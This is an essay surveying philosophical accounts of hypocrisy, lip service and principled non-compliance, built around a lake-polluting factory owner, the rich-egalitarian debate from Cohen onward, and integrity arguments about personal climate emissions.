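# Is it hypocritical to campaign for a rule you do not follow? Lip service, hedging and public commitments

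## What hypocrisy is, and what else a mismatch can be

People and organisations often campaign for rules they do not yet follow. A millionaire might argue for a higher top rate of tax while paying only what they currently owe, or a government might press the world to cut emissions while keeping its own coal plants running. When opponents call them hypocrites, such campaigners usually answer that supporting a rule for everybody does not oblige anyone to go first.

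A simple example illustrates most of the dispute. Ten factories on a lake all discharge waste into it. The owner of one campaigns for a pollution cap that would bind all ten, while her own factory keeps polluting.

Whether she is a hypocrite depends on two things the story leaves out. One is whether she pollutes openly or in secret. The other is whether she says only that the lake needs a cap or also calls the other nine owners poisoners, an accusation that fits her too.

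In this report, a *mismatch* is any gap between what someone says should be done and what she does. The owner plainly has one. Hypocrisy is a mismatch that deserves blame, and philosophers disagree about what makes it blameworthy. *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness* (Crisp and Cowton, 1994) traces the word to a Greek verb for answering, which came to mean playing a part on the stage. People still often picture a hypocrite as someone in a mask. But a mismatch alone is not enough for hypocrisy, as *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (Isserow and Klein, 2017) points out, because nearly everyone sometimes changes their views or gives in to a temptation such as cake.

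### Mismatches that need not be hypocrisy

Suppose the owner believes that she ought to stop polluting now, with or without a cap, and has ordered the filters. Then, in a bad quarter, she opens the valve one night and feels wretched about it. This is weakness of will, or akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Rossi (2021), in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, discusses the similar case of Ted Haggard, an American evangelical preacher who condemned homosexual sex from the pulpit while having it in private. If Haggard had lapsed once, confessed, given up his post and stopped condemning people, he would have been inconsistent, but "hypocrite" would seem the wrong word for him. Suppose instead that he kept lapsing, felt guilty every time, did nothing about it, and was still indignant at others who lapsed. He would be demanding that other people take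 responsibility while never doing so himself, and Rossi counts such a man a hypocrite despite his sincere guilt. So weakness of will is a defence only up to a point, and it doesn't excuse an owner who pollutes and regrets it every quarter but still writes furious letters about her neighbours.

A change of mind can also produce a mismatch. Last year the owner called the discharge a crime; this year, after reading more about the lake's chemistry, she thinks the waste is harmless and dumps it. If the reading changed her mind, she is not being hypocritical. Rossi's test case is Polly, a new geology graduate who says that working for an oil company would be deeply immoral. She then hears that the starting salary is 500,000, and a few weeks later she has joined BP because the science seemed less clear on a second reading. The salary might only have prompted honest research, and then it would be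 a fallacy to condemn her conclusion because of what led her to it. But if the money biased her reading of the evidence while she thought of herself as impartial, she has been pretending to herself. An owner who begins to doubt the cap in the same week that she receives the quotation for the filters should worry that she is doing the same.

Lies and broken promises are easier to separate from hypocrisy. If the owner forges readings to show that the fish are healthy, she lies about the lake. Kittay (1982), in *On Hypocrisy*, argues that a liar misrepresents some fact, whereas a hypocrite misrepresents herself. If the owner signs an agreement with the other nine to cut her waste by spring and does not, she wrongs the people who relied on her signature, and she would wrong them even if she had never preached. Asking for a cap is not a promise to act as though one existed. Ignorance can also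 cause a mismatch between what people say and what they do. In Rossi's example, foolish Fritz condemns parents who gamble, then sends 25,000 dollars to an e-mail correspondent who claims to be a prince, because he thinks one can always trust a prince. Fritz deserves some criticism, but not for hypocrisy.

*Lip service* means stating support for a rule while being ready to do or give up little or nothing for it. The owner signs the petition and lends her name to a leaflet, but doesn't help when the campaign needs money for a monitoring station. Her support can be lip service even if her factory happens to run clean, so lip service doesn't require a mismatch between what someone says and does. Bartel (2019), in *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia*, describes someone who loudly professes a duty to give money to every homeless person he meets, but lives in a rich town where he never meets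 any, and would refuse if he did. He has never broken his rule because he has never been in a position to follow it. Isserow and Klein compare moral talk to buying now and paying later, because the speaker gets esteem at once and is expected to act later. Someone offering lip service takes the esteem but never intends to do what is expected.

Another owner says at a public meeting that her factory pollutes and will go on polluting until all ten have to stop, because stopping alone would ruin her and leave the lake dirty. She would accept the same reason from any of the other nine. This is *principled non-compliance*, which means openly not following a rule that one works to have imposed on everyone, for a reason one would accept from anyone in the same position. Her reason may be a bad one, but it still matters that she believes it. Bartel gives the example of a person who thinks smoking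 marijuana is immoral except to relieve the pain of certain illnesses, and who has such an illness. If he sincerely but wrongly believes that he qualifies for the exception, he is mistaken rather than hypocritical, but he is a hypocrite if he only pretends to believe it.

Shea's *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* offers a way to tell whether an excuse is a pretext. Dave resents his girlfriend's lies but excuses his own because she overreacts to bad news and he does not. If she started lying only to people who overreact, Dave would still resent her and would change his principle by finding some other difference between them. The same test works for the lake. It involves giving the owner's excuse, word for word, to the factory across the bay and seeing whether she accepts it. If she finds some new difference, such as that the other factory is richer or closer to the beach, her excuse was a pretext.

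### Pretence

The oldest account holds that the fault in hypocrisy is pretence. Kittay starts with a sexist employer who hires a well-qualified woman to impress somebody and treats her with perfect respect. The puzzle is why people tend to condemn him both for his sexism and for hiding it, even though he behaves better than an open sexist would.

Kittay begins her answer with the three parts of a deception, which are a deceiver, someone deceived and something misrepresented. In hypocrisy, the deceiver misrepresents herself. Actors and spies do this too, so Kittay adds further conditions. Unlike an actor, the hypocrite has no recognised role from which the audience would know not to take her at her word. She also pretends to be better than she is, and does so in areas such as piety, virtue, love and friendship, where sincerity really matters because outward acts count only as signs of something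 inward. Kittay's hardest case is Schultz, a German who privately despises Jews but craves the approval of people who share his parents' tolerant views. To win that approval, he protects his Jewish friend Franck from the Nazis and dies in a concentration camp. Years later, Franck finds Schultz's diary and learns how he really felt. Kittay thinks Schultz injured Franck, even though he saved his life, by leading him to believe he was esteemed when he was not.

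The secret polluter fits this account well, as long as she lets her audience believe her factory is clean. The open polluter doesn't hide her pollution, but she might still be pretending about her reasons. If her factory could meet the cap cheaply, her rivals' factories could not, and she talks only about protecting the fish, then on Kittay's view she could be a hypocrite even though she is candid about her pollution.

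Kittay explains in a footnote that she leaves politics off her list of areas where sincerity matters because it mixes ideals with pragmatism and crude self-interest. She says the political hypocrite would need a separate essay. A campaign for a pollution cap is politics. Kittay also remarks that once a con-man's trick is exposed, the buyer cares more about the quality of the goods than about the salesman's sincerity. The people who drink from the lake may likewise care more about whether a cap would work than about whether the owner is sincere. So the pretence account is weakest for this kind of advocate, unless the advocate is also asking for trust or admiration.

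Isserow and Klein raise more general objections. Some hypocrites do not know they are hypocrites. A father who hides his smoking from his children and lectures them against it may be acting entirely for their sake. And nearly everybody polishes their image a little, so it is hard to see why hypocrites' polishing should be especially bad. Kittay can partly answer the last objection, because her account condemns pretence only where sincerity matters. She also allows that some hypocrisy is blameless. Franck passes as an "Aryan" and sometimes mouths anti-Semitic remarks to stay safe, which she compares to killing in self-defence. Rossi would rather say that Franck is no hypocrite at all. Their disagreement is mostly about the word, since both think he did nothing to be ashamed of.

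Crisp and Cowton thought that earlier writers went wrong by not recognising that hypocrisy comes in distinct forms. On their view, as Isserow and Klein report it, all the forms involve a failure to take morality seriously. That would shift attention from the owner's secrecy to her thinking. An open polluter who has carefully worked out how much the lake would benefit if she stopped may take morality more seriously than any other owner. Another who pollutes just as openly but has never thought about it does not take it seriously. As a definition, though, this is both too broad and too narrow. An avowed egoist takes morality very lightly but is no hypocrite. A fanatic who cannot live up to his own impossible demands may well be one, even though he takes morality very seriously.

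### Self-exemption

A different tradition faults hypocrites for making an exception of themselves. R. Jay Wallace, whose 2010 paper most later writers argue with, starts from the fact that blame hurts and everyone has an interest in avoiding it. The hypocrite protects her own interest but ignores the same interest in the people she blames, and so treats herself as worth more than they are.

Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, define a hypocrite about some norm as someone who has culpably violated it and who is disposed to blame others for violating it but not herself, with no justifiable reason for the difference. They call this a differential blaming disposition. Two examples explain the definition. Jeff and Kate both cheat on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and each finds out about the other. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks who he is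 to blame her. Her retort loses its force if Jeff feels remorse and blames himself just as much, so blaming others for a fault he shares is not enough to make him a hypocrite. The second example shows why the definition refers to dispositions. Laura once made a rude remark to a colleague and let herself off, but she has since become considerate and forgotten the episode. Although she does not blame herself, she is no longer a hypocrite, because she would blame herself if someone reminded her.

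On this account, whether the owner is a hypocrite depends on whom she blames, not on her secrecy. She makes no exception for herself if she campaigns for the cap without blaming anyone, or if she says that all ten owners, herself included, are wrecking the lake. She becomes a hypocrite when she condemns the other nine for poisoning the lake but excuses her own conduct as realism.

Fritz and Miller seem to have to acquit a secret polluter who hides her pipe and denounces her neighbours' pipes but hates herself for it, because she does blame herself. Shea takes this gap as evidence that hypocrisy has two forms, open and secret. Ann, the open hypocrite, steals and resents other thieves, but always thinks her own thefts are justified and makes no effort to hide them. Sally, the secret hypocrite, resented her ex-husband's affair and is now having one herself, which she knows is wrong and keeps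 quiet. Both expose other people to the pain of being blamed and believing they deserve it, while avoiding that pain themselves. Ann avoids it by never believing that she deserves blame, and Sally by making sure that nobody finds out. Ann should therefore become humbler, while Sally should own up and accept the blame.

This account fits the lake case better than any other. The open polluter who scolds her neighbours matches Ann, the guilty secret polluter matches Sally, and the open polluter who scolds nobody matches neither. But an owner who hides her waste, sees nothing wrong with dumping, and denounces it only to win praise is a problem for the account, because many readers would consider her a perfect example of a hypocrite. Shea grants that ordinary speakers would call her one, but holds that her real offence is dissembling and so excludes her from the vice proper.

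Isserow and Klein raise three more doubts about Wallace's version. People can be hypocritical in what they praise or advise, without blaming anyone. Seventeenth-century audiences had no great commitment to human equality, yet they easily recognised Molière's Tartuffe, who feigns piety to take over a rich man's household, as a hypocrite. And people call governments and companies hypocritical without first deciding whether a company can feel resentment.

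### Lost authority

Isserow and Klein instead define a hypocrite as someone who has undermined her claim to moral authority through a mismatch between her judgements and her actions. A moral authority is someone whose judgements a community takes especially seriously. People follow her advice, fear her disapproval and ask her about doubtful cases. A priest can have this position, and so can someone with firm views about recycling, among a few friends. People mostly acquire moral authority by talking, because listeners can't watch them all the time and so assume that they avoid what they condemn. Hypocrisy requires no special motive. The hypocrite may have schemed, or she may have set herself too high a standard.

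The secret polluter has undermined her claim to authority even if nobody ever finds the pipe. Isserow and Klein distinguish being entitled to authority from enjoying it, and compare a British monarch who converts to Catholicism, an act that undermines the entitlement by itself. The open polluter is in a better position because she can use what they call a disowning preface, such as "do as I say and not as I do". An owner who opens every speech by admitting that her factory pollutes is not offering herself as an example, so she claims less and has less to lose. But Isserow and Klein observe that the preface also tends to remove the impression that the speaker is committed to what she recommends. An owner who refuses on principle to go first would want to resist that inference, since she can be wholly committed to the cap without being committed to going first.

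The account explains some things that its rivals do not, such as why charges of hypocrisy spread from one subject to another. People will call a vegan who praises her diet as good for the environment a hypocrite if she never takes the bus, because they doubt her authority on the environment in general. The account also applies to organisations without any theory of corporate feelings, since calling a company hypocritical means that nobody should take its pronouncements on the subject seriously.

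Shea objects that people like Ann, who openly exempt themselves, do not undermine any standard they have signalled, since the standard they announce already includes the exemption. Another worry is that lost authority may be a consequence of hypocrisy rather than hypocrisy itself. Isserow and Klein reply that nobody has given a satisfactory account of what the hypocrisy itself would then be. That is fair, but it leaves them with less to say about blame than about trust. An owner who honestly overestimated her resolve has lost some claim to guide others, but it is not obvious that she has done much wrong.

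### Vice

Rossi builds on Dan Turner's proposal that a hypocrite is someone with a "disparity pair" that expresses her values. The pair might be words that clash with deeds, or pretended beliefs that clash with real ones. Turner conceded that having such a pair is not sufficient for hypocrisy, because a change of mind also produces one and is not hypocritical. Rossi keeps the disparity pair as a requirement and adds a condition about character.

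The pair can clash in three ways. Two claims may contradict each other. An action may violate a claim about what one ought to do. Or one half of the pair may be a false belief about the other half, as when Polly believes that evidence moved her and money did. For the clash to be hypocritical it must also reflect badly on the person by displaying one of four vices, or an attitude typical of one. Pretentiousness is knowingly presenting oneself to others as better than one is, for some advantage. Self-righteousness is falsely seeing oneself as exemplary. Complacency is unjustified satisfaction with one's own goodness, and partiality is treating oneself or one's favourites as deserving what one would not extend to others. What they share, Rossi suggests, is that the person represents herself as better than she is. (Rossi's earlier paper, *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* (2018), took a different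 line, on which readiness to accept blame from others was part of the test.)

The open polluter may not be inconsistent at all, since "There should be a cap on all ten of us" does not contradict polluting while there is no cap. "Dumping waste is wrong" does conflict with dumping it, at least if moral judgements cover everyone in relevantly similar circumstances, as Rossi argues. But Rossi also holds that actions alone can express values, so a person who gives publicly to a wildlife charity and secretly to a corrupt oil company counts as inconsistent. Campaigning to save the lake might likewise express a concern for it that conflicts with dumping waste there. If so, whether the polluter is a hypocrite depends on whether she shows a vice. The open polluter is hardly pretentious, since she hides nothing, but she could be complacent if making speeches has left her feeling that she has done enough.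 The secret polluter is pretentious almost by definition if she uses a clean image to her advantage.

This account handles the awkward cases better than its rivals do because it has four vices to draw on. It distinguishes the two Haggards from each other, and the honest convert from the greedy one. Everyday usage seems to fit it to some extent, since Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2013), in *Hypocrisy*, found people less inclined to call an inconsistency hypocritical when its motive was kind. But the account is hard to apply. Anyone who wants to know whether the owner is a hypocrite must first find out whether she is complacent or self-righteous, and her speeches and her pipe will not settle that. Rossi accepts this consequence and recommends that people be more careful with the accusation.

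### The sceptics

Bartel argues that the word "hypocrisy" is unnecessary, because every case people call hypocrisy is either deception about what one really believes or weakness of will in acting on what one sincerely believes. He asks the reader to imagine a man who thinks gambling is wrong, campaigns for stricter laws against it, and occasionally bets. Some such gamblers hide their bets out of shame. Others admit to them in public, perhaps as a warning, and deceive nobody. The open gambler's fault is a kind of irrationality, and whether it is also a moral fault depends on one's ethical theory. His advice may still be excellent. For example, children would do well to listen to a father who smokes but tells them not to.

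Bartel's two headings, deception and weakness of will, settle much of the lake example. If the secret polluter does not believe in the cap, she is deceiving people. If she believes that she must stop now and cannot bring herself to do it, she is weak. An open polluter who believes in the cap, never thought that she should stop alone, and says so is neither deceptive nor weak, so Bartel would have nothing to charge her with. But Ann and Dave are harder for him to explain. Ann is not deceiving others, and her will is not weak, since she does nothing wrong by her own standards. One could stretch "deception" to cover self-deception, but that would still miss what people object to in Ann, which is that she has one rule for herself and another for everyone else.

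In a 2019 paper, Daniela Dover denies that criticising others for what one does oneself is wrong in itself. She imagines Harold, a governor who hires prostitutes and campaigns against people who do the same. If hiring prostitutes is wrong, Harold should stop doing it, and it would be absurd for him to stop criticising it just to be consistent. If it is fine, he should stop criticising it. In both cases, what he should do depends on the facts about prostitution, and the demand for consistency adds nothing. Following that demand can even be a mistake, because "it is better to be half right than all wrong", as Dover puts it. In the lake example, if the waste is killing the fish, nobody should want the owner to restore her consistency by dropping the campaign.

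In *Hypocrisy and Conditional Requirements*, Brunero replies that Dover has misread the requirement to practise what you preach, which can mean two things. On the narrow-scope reading, the requirement covers only the practising: if you preach it, morality requires you to practise it. On the wide-scope reading, it covers the whole conditional: morality requires that, if you preach it, you practise it. On the narrow reading, preaching creates a duty to practise, so a writer who criticises a friend for taking an innocent break would lose the right to take one himself, which is silly. The reverse narrow reading, on which failing to practise creates a duty not to preach, has a worse result. A member of a fascist party would have a moral reason not to criticise fascists, because he is one. The wide reading creates neither duty. It forbids criticising something while doing it, and you can comply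 by stopping either one.

So the requirement never obliges the owner to give up her criticism. If polluting is wrong, she has a duty to stop polluting regardless of what she has said. Giving up her criticism would end the hypocrisy but leave her polluting, and Brunero accepts that curing hypocrisy is not always an improvement. He also thinks the extra requirement is worth having because it lets us count the faults correctly. The man who exposed Haggard thought the preaching was wrong, and Haggard's church thought the sex was wrong, but both could see that doing the two together was a further wrong.

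This seems to answer Dover's charge that the requirement gives bad advice. It does not explain why the combination is wrong. Brunero leaves that question to others, and he allows that the explanation might be insincerity in one case and complacency in another. He also considers only people who *criticise* others for doing what they do themselves, so an owner who asks for a cap but criticises nobody for polluting without one does not violate the requirement.

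### Standing to blame, and the truth of what was said

When Kate asks Jeff who he is to blame her, she is challenging his *standing to blame*, meaning his entitlement to criticise her for cheating, without denying that she cheated. Fritz and Miller argue that hypocrites lose this entitlement. On their account, someone with a differential blaming disposition rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality, and therefore the equality of persons. That equality is what gives anybody the right to blame others, and whoever rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right. Hypocrites therefore forfeit their right to blame, but only for the norm about which they are hypocritical.

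Fritz and Miller's argument is meant to answer Macalester Bell, who had pointed out that people also blame others in petty, mean and arrogant ways, and that nobody thinks the arrogant lose their standing to blame. They reply that hypocrisy, unlike arrogance, undermines the basis for blame. The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a man who denies that anyone has a right to property does not obviously lose the right to his own coat. Still, most people share Kate's reaction, and one can accept that hypocrites lack standing without being sure why. Fritz and Miller also hold that standing is only one consideration among several, so blame from someone who lacks it may sometimes be appropriate.

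Hypocrisy does not make a claim false. To infer that a claim is false because the speaker does not live by it is the *tu quoque* fallacy, from the Latin for "you too". Isserow and Klein imagine a friend with a wardrobe full of furs who criticises someone for buying a mink coat. The friend may be in no position to condemn the purchase and still be right about the mink. She has lost only her own authority, so she must rely on her reasons. The owner across the bay who answers a speech about dying fish with "you pollute too" may have answered a reproach, but he has not answered the case for the cap, which depends on what is happening to the fish. If the speech only proposed the cap and reproached no one, it is not clear that his remark answers it at all.

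We can fairly draw conclusions about what a person says from how she behaves, but doing so takes an extra step. Isserow and Klein mention two such inferences: a person who ignores her own standard may not be a careful judge of difficult cases, and her failure may suggest that the standard asks too much. If the owner will not fit filters to her own factory, perhaps filters cost more than her leaflets claim, which the council can check by asking for the price.

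## The view that advocates should follow the rule they propose

Many people would tell the lake owner to fit her filters now, whether or not the cap is introduced. If she believes what she says about the fish, she already has a reason to stop, and a law would only add a fine. Philosophers have mostly debated this using a different example, a rich person who campaigns for redistribution but keeps the money it would take from her. But a gift of money helps the recipient even if nobody else gives, whereas not every kind of restraint does good when only one person practises it.

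In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich*, Cohen (2000) asked how a rich egalitarian could think that her conduct matched her principles. G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher from a communist family, included himself in the question, since he earned well and gave away only a small fraction of his income. In *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, the lecture version of the paper, he remembers Harold Lever, a millionaire Labour politician, taking calls on a phone-in show in the 1970s, when the party was in danger of insolvency. A caller asked why Lever didn't clear the debt himself, since he would still have plenty left. Lever and the host treated the question as ridiculous and never answered it, but Cohen thought it was a good question, whatever the answer.

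Cohen's puzzle concerns someone who believes in equality, keeps her money, and thinks that keeping it is consistent with her principles. Cohen doesn't doubt that she believes in equality. He asks whether she has a justification, meaning a reason why keeping the money is not a failure. He sets aside the person who says that she ought to give more but is no saint. That person has an excuse, since she concedes that she should have acted differently and asks for some leniency.

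### Cohen's list of defences

Much depends on why she wants equality. Suppose she hates the way inequality divides people from one another. In a society of eighty million poor people and twenty million rich ones, giving her money away would move her across the line without removing it. Cohen accepts that she is consistent if she really denies that inequality is unjust, though he suspects that people hate the division partly because the poor have reason to feel wronged by it. Or suppose she only thinks it would be good if everyone had enough for a decent life. She can think so without having a duty to bring it about, just as Cohen might want more neo-Gothic buildings in London without having to join a society for the purpose. (If she is very rich, she can't add that her gifts might fail to make anyone's life good, because she could pay for an operation that plainly would.)

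Someone who thinks inequality is unjust cannot use these defenses. By her own account, her surplus is part of the injustice, and she could give it to people who suffer from that injustice.

A rich egalitarian may answer that her money would make too little difference to matter. Cohen replies that lifting twenty people out of dire straits when five million are in them is a numerically tiny achievement, but not an unimportant one. Nearly all rich egalitarians give something, and a person who gives a little can hardly dismiss a much larger gift as too small to bother with. The defence works better for people who value equality itself, because one donor can barely change the relation between what different people have. It works badly for people whose real concern is the worst off, and Cohen guesses that this describes most egalitarians.

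A more theoretical defence is that justice is the state's task. The political philosopher John Rawls held that principles of justice apply to a society's basic institutions, and that individuals do their part by supporting those institutions and obeying their rules. Ronald Dworkin gave the related reason that a state owes everyone equal concern because it claims the right to govern everyone, whereas a private citizen claims no such right and so does not owe strangers equal concern. On this view, citizens must press the state to do better but need not take on its duties themselves.

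Cohen doubts that equality depends on the state in this way. In Dworkin's own best-known example, shipwrecked immigrants agree to divide an island's resources equally before they have decided whether to have a state. *Limitarianism Institutionalism and Justice* (2016) raises a similar difficulty for limitarians, who think that nobody should hold more than a certain amount of wealth. It claims that the plausible grounds for such a limit don't fit the view that justice binds institutions and not individuals or companies. If great fortunes are objectionable because the money could meet urgent needs, their owners could use it to meet those needs before any law takes it.

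Another Marxist defence is that the real injustice is unequal power, which charity does not change. Cohen thinks it would be grotesque to tell a poor man that one will not help him because one objects to the system rather than to his poverty. He agrees that earning a decent living is better than depending on the rich, but that does not justify leaving someone with neither a decent living nor charity.

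Cohen spends most effort on a defence from Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher who favours redistribution. Nagel thought it reasonable to tax people for the sake of the poor but unreasonable to expect them to give the same sum voluntarily, partly because deciding to give strains the will so much. Cohen answers that a donor who sets up a standing order at the bank has to decide only once. He also distinguishes the difficulty of an act from its cost. Signing a large cheque is easy, but losing the money hurts, and it hurts just as much when the tax office takes it.

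He then describes a thought experiment that he credits partly to Martin Wilkinson. A voter finds a ballot paper and a standing-order form side by side. Her vote for the Equality Party will count only if it decides the election, and her standing order will take effect only if the party loses. If the party wins, it is certain to tax her exactly the amount on the form. If she is willing to cast the vote, she can't claim that signing the form takes more willpower than she has, because each would cost her the same sum if it took effect. This seems to refute the argument about willpower.

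It doesn't address Nagel's other point, about falling behind one's peers, and here Cohen concedes something. A tax takes money from all the rich together, so each keeps her place among them. A father who gives alone has to explain to his daughter why another child got a new bicycle and she did not. He may also want savings, because an unequal society won't support his children if they fall into hardship. Cohen grants that these reasons have substance, as does the thought that people used to wealth may feel its loss more than others feel never having had it. He also allows that some rich egalitarians do more for equality by keeping their money and the influence it buys, more plausibly in the United States than in Britain. He declines to say how much weight any of these reasons should have, and he reaches no verdict. But a bicycle and some savings don't cost very much, so the need for them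 justifies keeping only part of a fortune, and a smaller share of a larger one.

### Returning the wallet

In *Against Champagne Socialists* (2022), Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman say that Cohen was too lenient with the rich egalitarian. Someone who sees a neighbour drop his wallet ought to give it back, and it would be strange to wait for the police to make her. Similarly, they argue, a rich egalitarian who says that the poor have a stronger claim to her surplus than she does should give it to them without waiting to be taxed, especially if she knows that she won't be.

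Their main example is Bernie Sanders. By their figures, he paid an effective tax rate of 26 percent in 2018 while campaigning on a platform that would have taken more than 40 percent from him, and he gave 18,950 dollars in deductible charitable gifts, or 3.3 percent of his income. That implies an income of about 574,000 dollars and a difference in tax of roughly 80,000. In the magazine, Brennan and Freiman ask only that he give away what he thinks the state should take. They are harsher in *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't Be So Rich* (2020), a post on the blog 200-Proof Liberals announcing their journal paper of the same title. There they tell egalitarians to donate most of their income and call those who don't "morally blameworthy" hypocrites. The milder demand is much easier to defend, because an advocate who has already said that people like her could bear that burden can't easily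 call it excessive.

Surplus income may not be like a dropped wallet. Pleasants (2023), in *If You're an Egalitarian … So What?*, argues that comparisons with stolen goods are misleading. Stolen goods belong to somebody in particular, and anyone who knowingly keeps them risks prosecution and general contempt, while hardly anybody objects to a professor's savings. The point about contempt seems weak, because the question is what the egalitarian's own principles imply, and her neighbours' opinions don't settle that. The point about ownership is better, because she can think the distribution is unfair without thinking that her 80,000 dollars belongs to a particular family across town.

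Brennan and Freiman have an example that partly repairs the analogy. A host cuts a giant pie into a hundred very uneven slices, and ninety-eight guests eat theirs. You have a huge slice left and Mary has a tiny one, and she asks you to share. It would be absurd to refuse on the grounds that sharing won't correct the overall distribution. Mary never owned any of your slice, yet she seems to have a fair complaint if you refuse. But she is the only other person with any pie left, so you know whom to share with and when you have done enough. A donor facing millions of poor people has to decide both for herself, which is some reason to want a tax but no reason to give nothing until there is one.

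Brennan and Freiman also claim that the usual defences would cancel a duty Rawls's followers accept, the duty to support just institutions. One vote for Sanders won't decide an election, so anyone who thinks a gift is too small to be obligatory should think the same about the vote.

This is a good reply to the drop-in-the-ocean defence, but it doesn't work against every defence on the list. People who say justice is the state's task don't undermine the duty to support just institutions, because they hold that individuals have this duty instead of a duty to give. The reply also fails against defences about cost. Voting takes an hour and the gift costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a person can accept the small burden and refuse the large one without contradicting herself. Perhaps she should accept both, but the comparison with voting doesn't prove it.

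Brennan and Freiman also make two concessions that matter beyond the redistribution debate. They think Sanders may take private donations while calling for public financing of elections, because elections are contests and a candidate who gives up private money alone is less likely to change the rules. They also excuse someone who calls climate change serious and still drives, because one driver's restraint would help no one. So even these stern critics of rich egalitarians think an advocate's duty to follow her own rule depends on what she would achieve by following it alone.

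### How much of a life the demand may take

Colin Macleod (2012), in *If You're a Libertarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, thinks that critics use too few categories to judge conduct. He distinguishes bad, decent, good and heroic behaviour. Decent behaviour is permissible, but it falls short of fully honouring one's principles. Macleod calls a rich socialist decent if she gives some money to the cause, campaigns for reform and would willingly pay the higher taxes, but keeps most of her surplus in the meantime. Similarly, a player who thinks the rules of a game unfairly favour him, and supports changing them, doesn't cheat by playing under them until they change, though he isn't the best of sportsmen.

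Part of Macleod's reason is that socialists are also democrats, so they can accept an elected government's laws as legitimate even when they consider them unjust. That explains why the rich socialist shouldn't seize her neighbour's money, but not why she may keep her own, since the same laws would let her give it away. A better defence is the idea that socialism is a joint undertaking, in which people take on burdens together through institutions and nobody has to bear them alone. Even on this defence she is only decent, and Macleod warns her against being smug.

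He thinks rich libertarians are in a worse position. Robert Nozick, the leading libertarian philosopher, held that people own whatever they got through just acquisition and voluntary transfer, and that past injustices should be rectified. A rich libertarian knows that slavery and colonial theft helped shape who owns what today. He can't wait for a redistributive tax, because he thinks such taxes are wrong, and he can't appeal to the majority's decision, because he denies that majorities may settle property rights. By his own principles, part of his fortune probably belongs to someone else, so the wallet analogy applies to him rather well.

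A different objection is that a duty to live by one's principles has no clear stopping point. Schmidtz (2023), in *What Does Egalitarianism Require?*, contrasts giving to the hungry with pulling a drowning child out of a pond. The rescuer can return to her own life the next morning, but people will still be hungry. People therefore have to set limits, such as an allowance for charity, and those limits will inevitably be somewhat arbitrary. Cohen spent some days analysing justice and others helping students, telling jokes and choosing wine for his college. Schmidtz can't see that Cohen was being immoral on any of those days, and he refuses to take seriously a theory that counts simply "living a life" as hypocrisy. Yet Schmidtz sides with Cohen in the end, because he thinks personal morality requires more of people than they can fairly demand of one another.

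Schmidtz's argument is good against a duty to give without limit. It has less force against the milder demand on Sanders, because a proposed tax rate already contains a limit, which the advocate chose herself. She can still reply that the tax would burden her more if she alone paid it, which returns to the example of Molly's bicycle.

Some critics suspect a less flattering solution to the puzzle. Paul (2023), in *Paradoxes of Egalitarianism*, agrees with Cohen that almost all the defences fail. He reports that Nagel, reviewing Cohen's book, admitted that he could have given away everything he earned above the national average, and that the justifications he could think of for not doing so struck him as rationalisations. Paul's own explanation is that rich egalitarians favour taxes that barely touch them. Governments mostly tax income, while great fortunes consist mainly of unsold assets that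 have gained value. He notes that American households were worth about 100 trillion dollars in 2017, and that the federal government collected about 3 trillion in tax.

If Paul is right, many rich egalitarians could obey the rules they propose without much pain, and the complaint against them would concern the costs they are ready to bear rather than any gap between word and deed. But he overstates it when he writes that no one of consequence has proposed taking wealth. Elizabeth Warren campaigned for the presidency in 2019 on an annual tax on fortunes above 50 million dollars. (Brennan and Freiman put her own at over 10 million, so she might well not have paid it.)

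### Integrity, and the case of climate

The view applies to more than money. As Paul points out, Saul Smilansky analysed the general problem in "On Practicing What We Preach" (1994), six years before Cohen's paper. In 2010, Marion Hourdequin, an environmental philosopher, applied a version of the view to climate change, the case that Brennan and Freiman exempt. Many philosophers believed that individuals should work for a political solution to climate change but had no duty to cut their own emissions. Hourdequin replied that a person of integrity keeps her political and personal commitments consistent. She thought it would be odd for a climate activist to be careless about her own emissions, as it would be for a plantation owner to call for the abolition of slavery while keeping slaves.

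Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, argues that people have some obligation to work towards a collective political solution to climate change. They also ought to live with integrity, which at the least means that their actions match their convictions and that they stick to both. Someone with both obligations should therefore cut her own emissions too, unless she is already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect of her. This duty is prima facie, so other considerations can outweigh it. For example, Al Gore may fly around the country to give talks about the climate, and a parent may weigh her children's welfare against her emissions. Hedberg's working rule is that people should do a little more than they do now, and he firmly condemns only emissions that are unnecessary and serve nothing the person values.

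This argument has the advantage that it doesn't depend on showing that one person's emissions hurt anybody. But it is hard to say why political conviction should call for private cuts at all. The lake owner wants a cap on ten factories, and her campaign already matches that conviction. Hedberg illustrates the problem with an atheist who cares about the climate. She doesn't betray her commitment by failing to pray for a solution, because she thinks prayer would achieve nothing. He concedes that if private cuts did nothing for political action, it would be hard to see why failing to make them showed any lack of integrity. He argues that they do help, by showing others that the advocate is sincere and by modelling the change she wants. This depends on how other people react, so it may be true of only some campaigns.

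Hourdequin goes further in *Environmental Ethics and Confucius*, an interview with Marshall. She says that integrity might be a reason to resign from a committee whose work one rejects, even if resigning will change nothing, and that acting on one's climate concerns can be a way of bearing witness to a wrong. This is partly right, but an owner who says at every meeting that all ten factories, including hers, are ruining the lake is already bearing witness. Hourdequin also warns against using integrity as a "cudgel" on people who care about the climate and drive a sick child home from school.

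Her slaveholder is a far more compelling example than her careless activist. Everyone agrees that he must free his slaves at once, whatever the law says or other planters do. Brennan and Freiman's best cases are equally compelling: an employer who must not turn away black applicants merely because the law permits it, and a prosecutor who must release a framed prisoner even though the police will go on framing others. In each case, one agent acting alone can completely end the wrong done to a particular person. A gift to someone in poverty comes fairly close to this. Closing one pipe out of ten may or may not come close. If the owner's waste makes the children who swim beside her factory ill, she has a strong reason to stop today. But her reason is much weaker if the fish will die unless at least eight factories stop, and what stopping would cost her may outweigh it.

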